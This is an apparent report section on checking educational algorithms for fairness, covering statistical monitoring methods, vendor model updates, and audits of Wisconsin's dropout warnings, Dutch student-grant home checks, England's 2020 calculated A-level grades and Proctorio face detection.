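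The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training data that did not recur. So the original 99% was never a realistic baseline. The data had also drifted, but checks on one variable at a time missed much of the change. Between one autumn and the next, nearly every variable looked stable, yet a second model could classify student records by year almost perfectly.

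Another Pythia model, based on students' backgrounds and past grades, was much steadier, but each autumn it performed worse for first-year students than for older ones because it had no university grades for them. Its score on a combined measure of precision and the share of at-risk students caught was 16–20% lower for first-years. The gap disappeared by spring. A yearly average would have partly hidden this problem, which affected new students when early help could have been most useful.

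### Changes to the vendor's model

A tool built on a language model can change overnight. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. Vendors can also change a tool's instructions or filters without changing the model.

A school often cannot find out which model its pupils are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one the company had evaluated. Six had terms of use that restrict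 or could discourage independent testing.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes by repeatedly requesting a single token from a model and recording the probabilities it assigns. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. This method can alert a vendor to a change in the model it buys but does not show whether the change affects learners.

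*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 language models to grade essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models to measure how version changes affect marking. Every change made the marking harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary school exam. A school that switched versions between two terms could therefore report a fall in writing standards that never happened. Regrading the same 20 essays after each change detected four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

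Those essays show a change in the average mark, but the average may hide a change for one group. The reading tutor's district would need a fixed set of recordings from each group. If the new recogniser rejected more of the same dialect-B recordings than the old one did, the district would know that the increase came from a change in the model rather than in the children.

The standard that Microsoft signed requires notice of material changes, but it binds only the companies that adopt it. *Selecting the Right AI for Schools* is therefore no longer quite right that no existing framework requires a vendor to tell a district when the vendor replaces the model. Districts may not even know that a product contains AI. In Policy Analysis for California Education's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*, Alix Gallagher says that San Diego's school board is probably not the only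 one to find AI unexpectedly bundled into a contract. An annual software inventory would help if districts used it to ask vendors about updates as well as new purchases.

### How many students a comparison needs

The hypothetical college in the section on measures has an early warning system that catches 70% of future dropouts. Suppose the share falls to 60% in group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level, the college needs about 356 future dropouts from before the change and another 356 from after it:

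n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The college would need the same number in each group to detect a difference between 70% in group A and 60% in group B. Only students who are truly at risk count towards these totals. Group B has only 200 future dropouts a year, so comparing one year with the next would have about a 55% chance of detecting the fall. To show that the model had become worse for group B but not for group A, the college would need about 680 future dropouts from each group in each period.

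Pooling several years of data increases the sample size. Two years on either side of the change would give the college 400 dropouts from group B in each period, but students would spend two years with a worse model before the college had an answer. Pooling also makes sense only if the model stayed the same throughout each period.

Testing against a fixed limit is faster because the college does not have to estimate how well the model performed before. If the contract requires the model to catch at least 70% of future dropouts in every group, the college needs data on only about 172 future dropouts in a group to detect a fall to 60%. Group B has that many in a single year.

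A hierarchical model can help when many schools each have a few pupils from a group. It moves each school's estimated rate towards the average for all schools, and moves it furthest where there are few pupils. Suppose the reading tutor holds back 12% of ready dialect-B readers across a state, but 4 out of 10 in one school. If the model gives the state average the same weight as 40 children, its estimate for that school is (4 + 0.12 × 40) / (10 + 40), or about 18%. For a school where the tutor held back 80 out of 200, the estimate would be about 35%. This guards against overreacting to four cases, but it can also hide a real problem in a small school, so the state should publish the original counts beside the estimates.

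A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a tool is fair. If a model identifies 18 of the 30 future dropouts in a small group, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 42% to 75%. The model might be missing most of these students or doing better than the contract requires. The college should publish the interval and keep collecting data.

### Checking every week without crying wolf

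A school year has about 36 weeks. If the reading tutor is fair and the district runs an independent test each week at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. If each weekly test instead uses all the data collected so far, the probability falls to roughly 30%, which is still far too high. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

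A control chart is a simple remedy. It plots a rate over time and triggers an inquiry only when the rate moves outside limits that ordinary variation would rarely cross. Suppose teachers usually overturn 10% of the tutor's decisions to hold back dialect-B readers, and the tutor makes 100 such decisions a week. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Three standard errors above the usual rate is 19%, which is the trigger in the monitoring plan. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm over 36 weeks is about 7%. A control chart is slow to detect a small but lasting rise. A cumulative sum chart detects one sooner because it adds up small excesses from week to week.

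Another remedy is a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks it. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in terms of a sceptic who bets that a model is unfair. In a simplified version for the reading tutor, she starts with $1. Trained listeners repeatedly choose a pair of children who are ready for a harder book, one from each dialect group. After each pair, her money W changes as follows:

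new W = old W × [1 + 0.5 × (B − A)]

B is 1 if the tutor holds back the dialect-B child and 0 otherwise, and A is defined the same way for the dialect-A child. The bettor's money grows by half if the tutor holds back only the dialect-B child, shrinks by half if it holds back only the dialect-A child, and stays the same if it treats both children alike.

If the tutor holds back both groups equally often, she cannot expect to make money, and the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The district can therefore check her balance after every pair and act as soon as it reaches $20. Among children who read perfectly, the original recogniser holds back 90% of those who speak dialect B and 8% of those who speak dialect A, so she would need about ten pairs on average to reach $20. If the rates were 20% and 10%, she would need about 180.

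The full method adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results. The test can also check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, by subtracting the tolerance from each difference. Detection takes longer when the true gap is close to the tolerance. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating conventional tests without a correction gave far too many false alarms, and corrected tests usually took longer than betting to detect an unfair model.

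Chugg and colleagues did not test the method on educational data. It may also miss a gap that opens and then closes, such as Pythia's problem with first-year students, which came and went each autumn. A college would do better to run a separate test for each autumn.

### Access, use and learning gains

Error rates describe only the learners who use a tool. A recogniser could work equally well for both dialects and still widen the gap in reading, as this hypothetical example shows.

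| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with access to the tutor | 90% | 70% |
| Share of those children who use it regularly | 50% | 30% |
| Average gain for regular users | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average gain for all children, if others gain nothing | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |

The district needs all these figures to know what to fix. More licences will not help much if most children who already have access hardly use the tutor. Use can be very low, as it was in the Stanford study of an AI tutoring program.

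Schools also differ in how well they support the use of AI. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 90% said teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2025, but only 64% said staff had received any training in it. Most schools (58%) had no written AI policy, and 76% had no licence or contract for AI tutoring.

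The researchers combined seven measures, including policies, training and the availability of AI tutoring, into an index of how well each school had integrated AI. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored slightly lower, with the index falling by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of disadvantage. The gap was larger for charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) and private schools, which scored 0.23 to 0.44 standard deviations lower.

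Schools scored higher if the principal believed in AI's benefits, a teacher championed it, or money was available. But these factors did not explain why disadvantaged schools lagged. District size explained about a third of that gap among traditional public schools, probably because a large district can write one policy and organise training for many schools. A state might therefore narrow the gap more by providing shared support to small districts than by trying to persuade principals.

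According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools*, the study reveals unequal policies, training and infrastructure, not unequal access to AI tools. That claim is too strong for tutors, because most schools had no contract for one and the availability of tutoring is part of the index. Sofia Gonzalez teaches near Chicago in a school that receives federal Title I money because many of its pupils come from low-income families. In *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, she writes that many such schools are still trying to get access to AI tools, and that staff at her own school reported little or no use of them.

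Fewer than 2% of the principals who received an invitation to the survey are in the final sample, although the gaps stayed about the same when higher payments drew in more reluctant respondents. More importantly, the survey asked about schools and did not measure what pupils learned. A school could score highly because its principal uses AI for paperwork.

Trials are better evidence of learning. Campos and Singleton describe one by Bastani and colleagues that gave some students an AI tutor and others a version with guardrails meant to stop them from relying on it instead of learning. The guardrails changed the tutor's effect, so a district should record which version and settings each school uses. In a World Bank trial of after-school chatbot sessions in Nigeria, published in 2025, girls gained the most, as did students who already had better results. The same programme can therefore help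 girls catch up while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

A district can run its own comparison if it introduces a tutor in stages. Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for teaching literacy, in one sixth-grade classroom for five days before starting a larger pilot in part of the district (Education Week, 2026). If a district chooses by lottery which schools start first, it can compare their pupils' gains with those of pupils at schools still waiting. Comparing heavy users with light users is much less reliable, because motivated children may both practise more and learn more.

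Comparing results between subgroups requires a large trial. If two groups are equal in size, a district needs about four times as many pupils to detect a difference in gains between them as to detect an average gain of the same size. A small district could run the trial jointly with neighbouring districts.

### When help changes the outcome

An early warning system is meant to prompt help that keeps its predictions from coming true. If an adviser calls a student who would otherwise have dropped out, and the student stays, the prediction looks like a false positive in the records. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where better treatment can make a model appear to perform worse.

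This can distort a comparison between groups. In each group, the college's model flags 140 of the 200 students who would drop out without help. Suppose advisers prevent half of the flagged students in group A from dropping out, but only a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts the model flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Flagged students who stay because of the help | 70 | 35 |
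| Flagged students who still drop out | 70 | 105 |
| Unflagged students who drop out | 60 | 60 |
| Share of dropouts caught, according to the records | 54% | 64% |
| True share caught | 70% | 70% |

The model serves both groups equally well, but group B gets less effective help, which makes the model appear in the records to fail group A. A college that trusted the records might adjust the model in group A's favour and do nothing to improve the help group B gets. Retraining on these records would make things worse, because the model would rate students like the 70 whom advisers successfully helped as low risk, and future students like them might not get a call.

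The college should therefore record who received help, when and of what kind. It can compare students who received help with similar students who did not. When advisers cannot reach everyone on their list, they could call students of similar risk in random order and compare those they reached early with those still waiting. No student loses help, because there were too few appointments anyway. The college can also compare students just above and just below the cut-off, whose risks are almost the same. This method works well when many students are near the cut-off, but the college can learn little from it about those at the highest risk.

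Simple comparisons can be badly wrong. Purdue University reported better retention among students who took courses with its Course Signals system. According to Dutta, critics pointed out that students who stay longer have time to take more courses, including more that use Course Signals. Staying at the university may therefore have caused the exposure to the system, rather than the reverse.

### Is monitoring a form of surveillance?

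Students may object that checking a tool for fairness gives institutions another reason to watch them. Some institutions, such as Georgia State, already collect a lot of data about students. Dutta proposes a "Student Digital Twin" that would continually update a model of each student's grades, behaviour, finances and career interests. Gonzalez tells her pupils that an AI tracker will check their writing throughout the school year, and she worries that this contradicts her message about using AI well.

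The objection is strongest when monitoring requires new data about individuals, but much of it does not. A district can use the decisions the reading tutor already makes to calculate how often it holds back pupils in each group. It can also replay fixed recordings through the tutor without involving current pupils. If the district needs sensitive information, such as a child's dialect, it can use a voluntary survey.

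The district should also keep information about pupils' groups separate from the tool. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* concludes that using demographic data to check models does more for fairness than using it to make predictions. An analyst can hold the list of pupils' groups without giving the tutor, its vendor or the teachers access to it. The district should forbid the use of monitoring records for discipline, since pupils who fear punishment may avoid the tutor or use it differently, which would also make the data less reliable.

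These safeguards reduce the intrusion but do not remove it. The district still needs records of children whom the tutor treated correctly, and some families will not answer a voluntary survey. For a tool with minor effects, the district could accept a rougher check that uses less data. If a tool can seriously harm learners, and the district could check it only by collecting information that learners reasonably refuse to give, the district should leave the decision to a teacher.

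## Audits of systems that predict outcomes or allocate grades and checks

In an audit, a tool's owner or an outsider examines the tool's effects on different groups and documents the findings. Three of the best-documented cases in education concern dropout warnings in Wisconsin, home checks on students in the Netherlands, and the grades that England's exam regulator calculated in 2020. Wisconsin and the Netherlands stopped using their systems in 2023, after journalists investigated them. England withdrew its calculated A-level grades four days after students received them.

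### False alarms in Wisconsin

In 2022, 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated from high school on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that the state's Department of Public Instruction asked in 2011 for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. In 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which it hoped would help close such gaps.

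Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) scored students in grades 6 to 9 from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating on time. It used attendance, suspensions, school changes and test results, along with race, sex and family income. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the system labeled a student high risk if the score plus a margin of error was below 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for most students, so a student with a predicted 70% chance of graduating appeared in red on the school's list.

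In 2021 the department's own analysts, who had the student records and the models, compared the system's errors by race and concluded that it was not fair. The department did not tell schools about the findings. They became public because Todd Feathers, a reporter at the non-profit technology news outlet The Markup, obtained a summary through a public-records request. He reported that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students. In *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, Feathers also asked the department how many students of each race had received each risk label, by district, from 2012 to 2021.

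The system's labels did separate students by risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that just under 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and 97% of low-risk students. The Markup concluded that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. That figure makes the system sound worse than it was, because the high-risk label covered students with up to about a 75% predicted chance of graduating. Even accurate scores would have put many future graduates in that group.

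But a teacher who sees a red label may not know any of this. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The department's guide for schools did not mention that race was an input. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union wrote that they learned about the system only when Feathers contacted them.

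### Too many flags or too few?

The 42-point difference is more likely to be in the false-positive rate (the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged) than in the share of flagged students who graduated. The second reading is unlikely. Only 71% of all Black students graduated on time, and flagged Black students presumably did so less often. The figure for flagged white students would then have to be below 29%, but about 70% of all flagged students graduated.

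Perdomo and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores closer to 60. The model overstated the risk for both groups, but more for white students. If schools helped the students with the lowest scores first, they would reach white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

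A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who graduate | 940 | 710 |
| Flagged students | 60 | 400 |
| Flagged students who graduate | 48 | 240 |
| Share of graduates whom the system flagged | 5% | 34% |
| Share of flagged students who do not graduate | 20% | 40% |

Black graduates are far more likely than white graduates to have been flagged, yet flagged Black students are at greater risk of not graduating than flagged white students. Which problem matters more depends on whether a school uses flags to offer help or to single students out, and Wisconsin's schools did both. Counselors used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first, while middle schools in Racine once used them to pick students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive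 students to a separate classroom.

Abigail Swetz, the spokesperson for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, denied that the system was racist and said, "It's math that reflects our systems." She later told The Markup that the publication had misunderstood how the system worked, but did not say what it had got wrong. Less than six months after the story appeared, the department wrote to districts, without mentioning bias, that it was pausing the scores from 12 October 2023 while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs.

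### Did the warnings help students graduate?

Equal error rates would have done little for students if the warnings had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues obtained nearly a decade of the department's data and models, which let them check whether about 215,000 eighth-graders later graduated. They compared students just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Any difference in these students' graduation rates should come only from the label and whatever help it prompted.

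Among 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit, and they cover only students near a cutoff. They therefore don't support the report by The Markup, which had seen the work before publication, that the system had no effect on students it labelled high risk.

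The department also lacked the records needed to explain a weak result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state neither told schools how to use the scores nor systematically collected data on how schools used them. If the label had no effect, counselors may have ignored it, or the tutoring they arranged may not have worked.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% each model rated least likely to graduate, the same share that the state labelled high risk. Of the students chosen by the individual model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen by the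 school-level model.

They argue that this difference hardly matters, because help that adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating can do so whether that chance starts at 61% or 68%. This assumes that help works equally well for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If it works only for students who would otherwise drop out, the individual model has an advantage. Each model's worst-scoring 11% contains about 4,400 students. Roughly 1,700 of those identified by the individual model did not graduate on time, compared with 1,400 of those identified by the school-level model.

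School-level targeting can also miss struggling students in successful schools, but it does not label individual children, and it suits remedies that can't be assigned using individual scores, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two-thirds of the students at those five schools were Black or Hispanic. Sending money to them would resemble the grant programme the department wanted in 2011. The researchers warn that the result depends on Wisconsin's sharp economic segregation and may not hold in a place like New York City.

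In August 2026 the scores were still unavailable and the department was still evaluating the system's future. The state's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, its highest since at least 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. The rise does not show whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the rate would have been with them.

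### Home checks on Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can qualify for a special grant. From 2012 to 2023 the student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether some of them lived at the address they had given. It chose whom to check partly with a scoring formula that involved no machine learning. The formula gave more points to students who were in vocational education, were young or lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the formula scored more than 350,000 students.

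Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. An employee then went through each region's list and decided whom to investigate, usually with a home visit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) gives an example in which an 18-year-old vocational student living very close to home would attract attention sooner than a 22-year-old university student who had moved across the country.

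In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS, the investigative group Investico and other Dutch media reported that students with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those contesting DUO's accusations. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, later told the lower house of parliament that DUO had to stop using the risk model immediately. He also commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC, which had migration statistics only by postcode. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reports that PwC concluded DUO had indirectly discriminated. Dijkgraaf and the head of DUO apologised on 1 March 2024.

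DUO had meanwhile asked Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation, to examine the process. The foundation's first report, *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, came out the same day but contained no data on students' origins. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then matched DUO's records to its own and returned only totals by origin for each stage, rounded to the nearest ten.

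Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed in May. It compares students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The percentages below are approximations calculated from the addendum's totals and ratios for 2014.

| Stage in 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
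|---|---|---|---|
| Formula rates the student high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Employee selects the student for a check | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visit finds no misuse | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

The formula's inputs acted as proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63% of grant recipients in the lowest level of vocational education had such a background, compared with 13% at universities. The share was also much higher among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents than among those who lived far away. Age partly offset these effects, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the formula gave older students fewer points.

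Employees added more to the disparity than the formula did. Even among students the formula had rated high risk, employees were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. The auditors found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced. They suggest that instructions may have contributed, such as one to leave out student houses. Students who lodged with relatives were not exempt in this way, and registration with family was one of the grounds for a visit. The audit did not cover how the disparity arose at this stage, so the largest part of the overall disparity remains unexplained.

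### Checks that DUO's system could have passed

By 2019 the grant went mainly to vocational students, and the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. A reviewer who applied the four-fifths rule to the formula alone would have passed it. But employees still selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

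The 0.9 is misleading because missing data hid a disparity. DUO could not calculate a distance for students whose parents' address it did not know, so it put them in an "unknown" category instead of a high-risk one. About 71% of them had a non-European background, and many had probably come to the Netherlands without their parents. Among students whom the formula could score, it rated about 48% of those with a non-European background high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

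Precision, the share of checks that lead to a finding of misuse, would have made DUO look even better. In 2014, its visits led to such a finding for about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the other visited students. DUO could have used those figures to argue that it was checking the first group too little. The addendum attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking. More checks produce more findings, but that doesn't explain why a larger share of the checks led to one.

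Students in the two groups might have broken the rules at different rates. Employees might also have had stronger evidence before visiting some students, or inspectors might have judged the same evidence differently for the two groups. In the addendum, the auditors could not determine which of these explanations applied. DUO had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small, and the auditors could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

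At the appeals stage, too, a comparison by group showed no disparity in outcomes, since objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. But 85% of the students who objected in 2014 had a non-European background, and equal success rates do not make up for so many more of them having to appeal.

European discrimination law requires a rule to be appropriate and necessary, and frequent success alone does not meet that requirement. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors and had therefore broken data protection law. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* goes further, concluding that the system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race.

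### Looking for bias without data on origin

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the national statistics. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most, until further splits would make the clusters too small. It forms the clusters from 80% of the data and tests the differences between them on the other 20%, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for bias.

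The program divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Only university students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
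| More vocational students and students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

This test is weaker than it appears because the program used the same three facts about each student as DUO's formula, so its clusters were almost bound to reflect the formula's logic. Only the national statistics connected the third cluster to migration. Without them, an auditor would have learned that the formula singled out vocational students who lived near home, which was already clear from the rules. The method should be more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read. The researchers present it as a starting point for human experts.

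### The cost of an unfair selection

On 29 October 2024, a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because indirect discrimination in the selection had made the evidence unlawful, according to a note from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024). Two weeks later, the government decided to reverse every financial measure resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* puts the cost at €61 million for just over 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each.

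The reversal covers students who had broken the rules as well as those who had not. An agency that uses unfair criteria may therefore have its correct findings overturned along with its mistaken ones.

*Herzieningsverzoeken controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2025), from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, shows that DUO wanted to begin repayments before the Senate had approved the 2025 budget. The government was still dealing with the consequences in April 2026, when the ministry repeated the government's regret to parliament in *Studiefinanciering* (2026). A state commission has since cited DUO in advising public bodies to stop profiling people with data altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. A ban on such profiling would have removed DUO's formula, but employees choosing whom to check without it could still have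 produced much of the disparity.

### England's calculated grades

When the British government cancelled exams in March 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual had to find another way to award A-levels, which determine most university places in England. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual wanted the national results to stay close to those of earlier years, so in large classes its model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

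For each grade, the model estimated the share of a school's students who should receive it:

share in 2020 = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. q is the share predicted for the 2020 students from national data and their results at 16, and p is the share predicted in the same way for the earlier students. r is the proportion of the 2020 students for whom Ofqual had results at 16.

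Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A*. Based on results at age 16, national data predict that 14% of this year's class would get one, compared with 12% of earlier classes. Ofqual has age-16 results for 80% of this year's class, so its model adds 80% of the 2-point difference to the school's past rate, giving 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 11.6%. In a class of 25, that means about three A*s, which go to the top three students in the teacher's ranking. A fourth outstanding student would get a lower grade. If 4% of past students had failed, the model would also predict one failure in this class, and the lowest-ranked student could fail without having sat an exam.

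A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students take a subject. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for groups of five or fewer, the model for groups of more than about 15, and a mixture of the two for groups in between. This was statistically sensible, but the teachers' grades were generous, which gave students in small classes an advantage over those in large ones.

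Private schools tend to have smaller classes than state schools and colleges. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. About 39% of A-level grades across England were lower than the teachers' grades.

### Why Ofqual's equality analysis found no bias

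Ofqual published its own equality analysis on results day, 13 August 2020, in a technical report of more than 300 pages. Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in the calculated grades with the gaps in earlier exam results. The groups included boys and girls, ethnic groups, students with special educational needs and students from poorer families. The gaps had changed little, and Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence the process had introduced bias.

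A model built to reproduce each school's past results will usually pass that test, because it carries the old gaps forward. But moving from the teachers' grades to the calculated grades lowered the share of students with a C or better by about 10.4 percentage points for the poorest students and 8.3 points for the richest. Ofqual replied that teachers had tended to over-predict more for poorer students. That may be right, but nobody could check it for the 2020 students, because they never took the exams.

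The main complaint was that an individual student could lose a university place because earlier students at her school had done badly. This could happen even if the average grade for every ethnic group and income level was exactly right. Suppose two schools have the same mix of ethnic groups and incomes. If the model gives a talented student at the first school one grade too low and a weaker student at the second one grade too high, the group averages do not change, but the first student still receives the wrong grade for a reason she could not influence.

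Ofqual also tested candidate models on 2019 results. No teacher rankings existed for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task. Even so, in many A-level subjects the chosen model predicted the exact grade for only about two-thirds of students or fewer. Exam marking is also imperfect, but students who sit an exam can influence their result.

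Outsiders had little chance to find these problems in time. The Royal Statistical Society proposed two statisticians for Ofqual's advisory group, but they would not sign the required confidentiality agreement. Ofqual had consulted on its general approach and described it publicly, but it published the full method only when the results came out.

Scotland abandoned its calculated grades on 11 August. After student protests, England did the same on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A and A* grades in England rose from about 28% to 38%. Thousands of students had received different grades under the two sets, yet a fuller Ofqual analysis in November found no evidence that either set was systematically biased against disadvantaged students or those with protected characteristics.

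### What each auditor's access made possible

| Auditor | Access | Strongest finding | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's analysts | Student records and models | Unequal false alarms by race | Published nothing for schools to act on |
| The Markup | Public records, interviews, survey of districts | How schools and students experienced the labels | Effect on graduation |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Data and models from the state | Estimated effect of a label; value of school-level data | What schools did with the labels |
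| Dutch journalists | Students who contested decisions | A pattern that justified an inquiry | Students whom DUO scored and left alone |
| Algorithm Audit | DUO's data and national totals by origin | Disparity at each stage, including human selection | Why employees chose as they did |
| Ofqual | All grades, rankings and past results | Small changes in the gaps between groups | Whether individuals got the grade they deserved |

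The systems' owners had the best data, but two of these internal audits did little to protect students. Wisconsin's analysts found a problem, but the department kept using the system for about two more years. Ofqual's analysts chose a test that their model was almost certain to pass. An internal audit is more useful if the owner has to publish it and someone outside the team chooses the comparison.

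Journalists had much less data but more influence. Both DUO and Wisconsin stopped their systems within months of the stories, although Wisconsin did not give bias as its reason. Limited access to data also led to mistakes. Of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey, 38% said they used the scores, but state login records obtained by Perdomo and colleagues show that about two-thirds of districts did so regularly. The districts that replied may have differed from the rest, and the person who answered may not have known whether counselors were looking at the scores.

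Independent auditors with data from the system's owner produced the most complete evidence, but only after years of use, and they depended on what the owner had recorded. DUO could have collected better data without making more visits. If 4% of one group of Dutch grant recipients and 8% of another were breaking the rules, visiting about 550 randomly chosen students from each group would have given DUO an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 1,100 or so visits are fewer than half of the 2,810 it made to the students in the 2014 data. Random visits would have troubled some honest students, but they would have spread that burden evenly and let DUO test whether its risk factors were justified.

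## Audits of proctoring, AI-writing detection and automated scoring

Algorithm Audit could measure the disparity in DUO's home checks because DUO had records of both the students it visited and those it did not. A student who suspects that exam software works badly for her group has only her own experience to go on, while the university or the vendor holds all the other records.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

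Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, a program that looks for a face in the webcam image (face detection) before it shows the exam questions. Some exam software also checks whether the face belongs to the right person (face recognition). *Watching the watchers* (2022), a study of the software used in American law exams, notes that a law student caught cheating may never be allowed to practise.

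Pocornie, who was not accused of cheating, complained that Proctorio often failed to find her face. She saw messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and she sometimes had to log in again in the middle of an exam. She eventually took exams with a lamp shining in her face, which she said her white fellow students did not have to do. The university denied that skin colour was the cause. *Webcam exam software "discriminatory," doesn't recognize darker skin tones, says student* (NL Times, 2022) reported that she took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, in July 2022. The Institute's rulings are not binding.

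### Why the interim and final decisions differed

In December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had presented enough facts to create a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had done so in a case about an algorithm. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that the Institute relied on both sides' agreement that the software had caused her trouble on several occasions, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Pocornie had no effective way to examine Proctorio herself, so the Institute accepted this general research instead of statistics on the product.

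The burden of proof then moved to the university, whose evidence was weak. Proctorio had told the university that an outside study had found no sign of discrimination, but the study was not public. The university's log data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students because, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, other students' login times were missing. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

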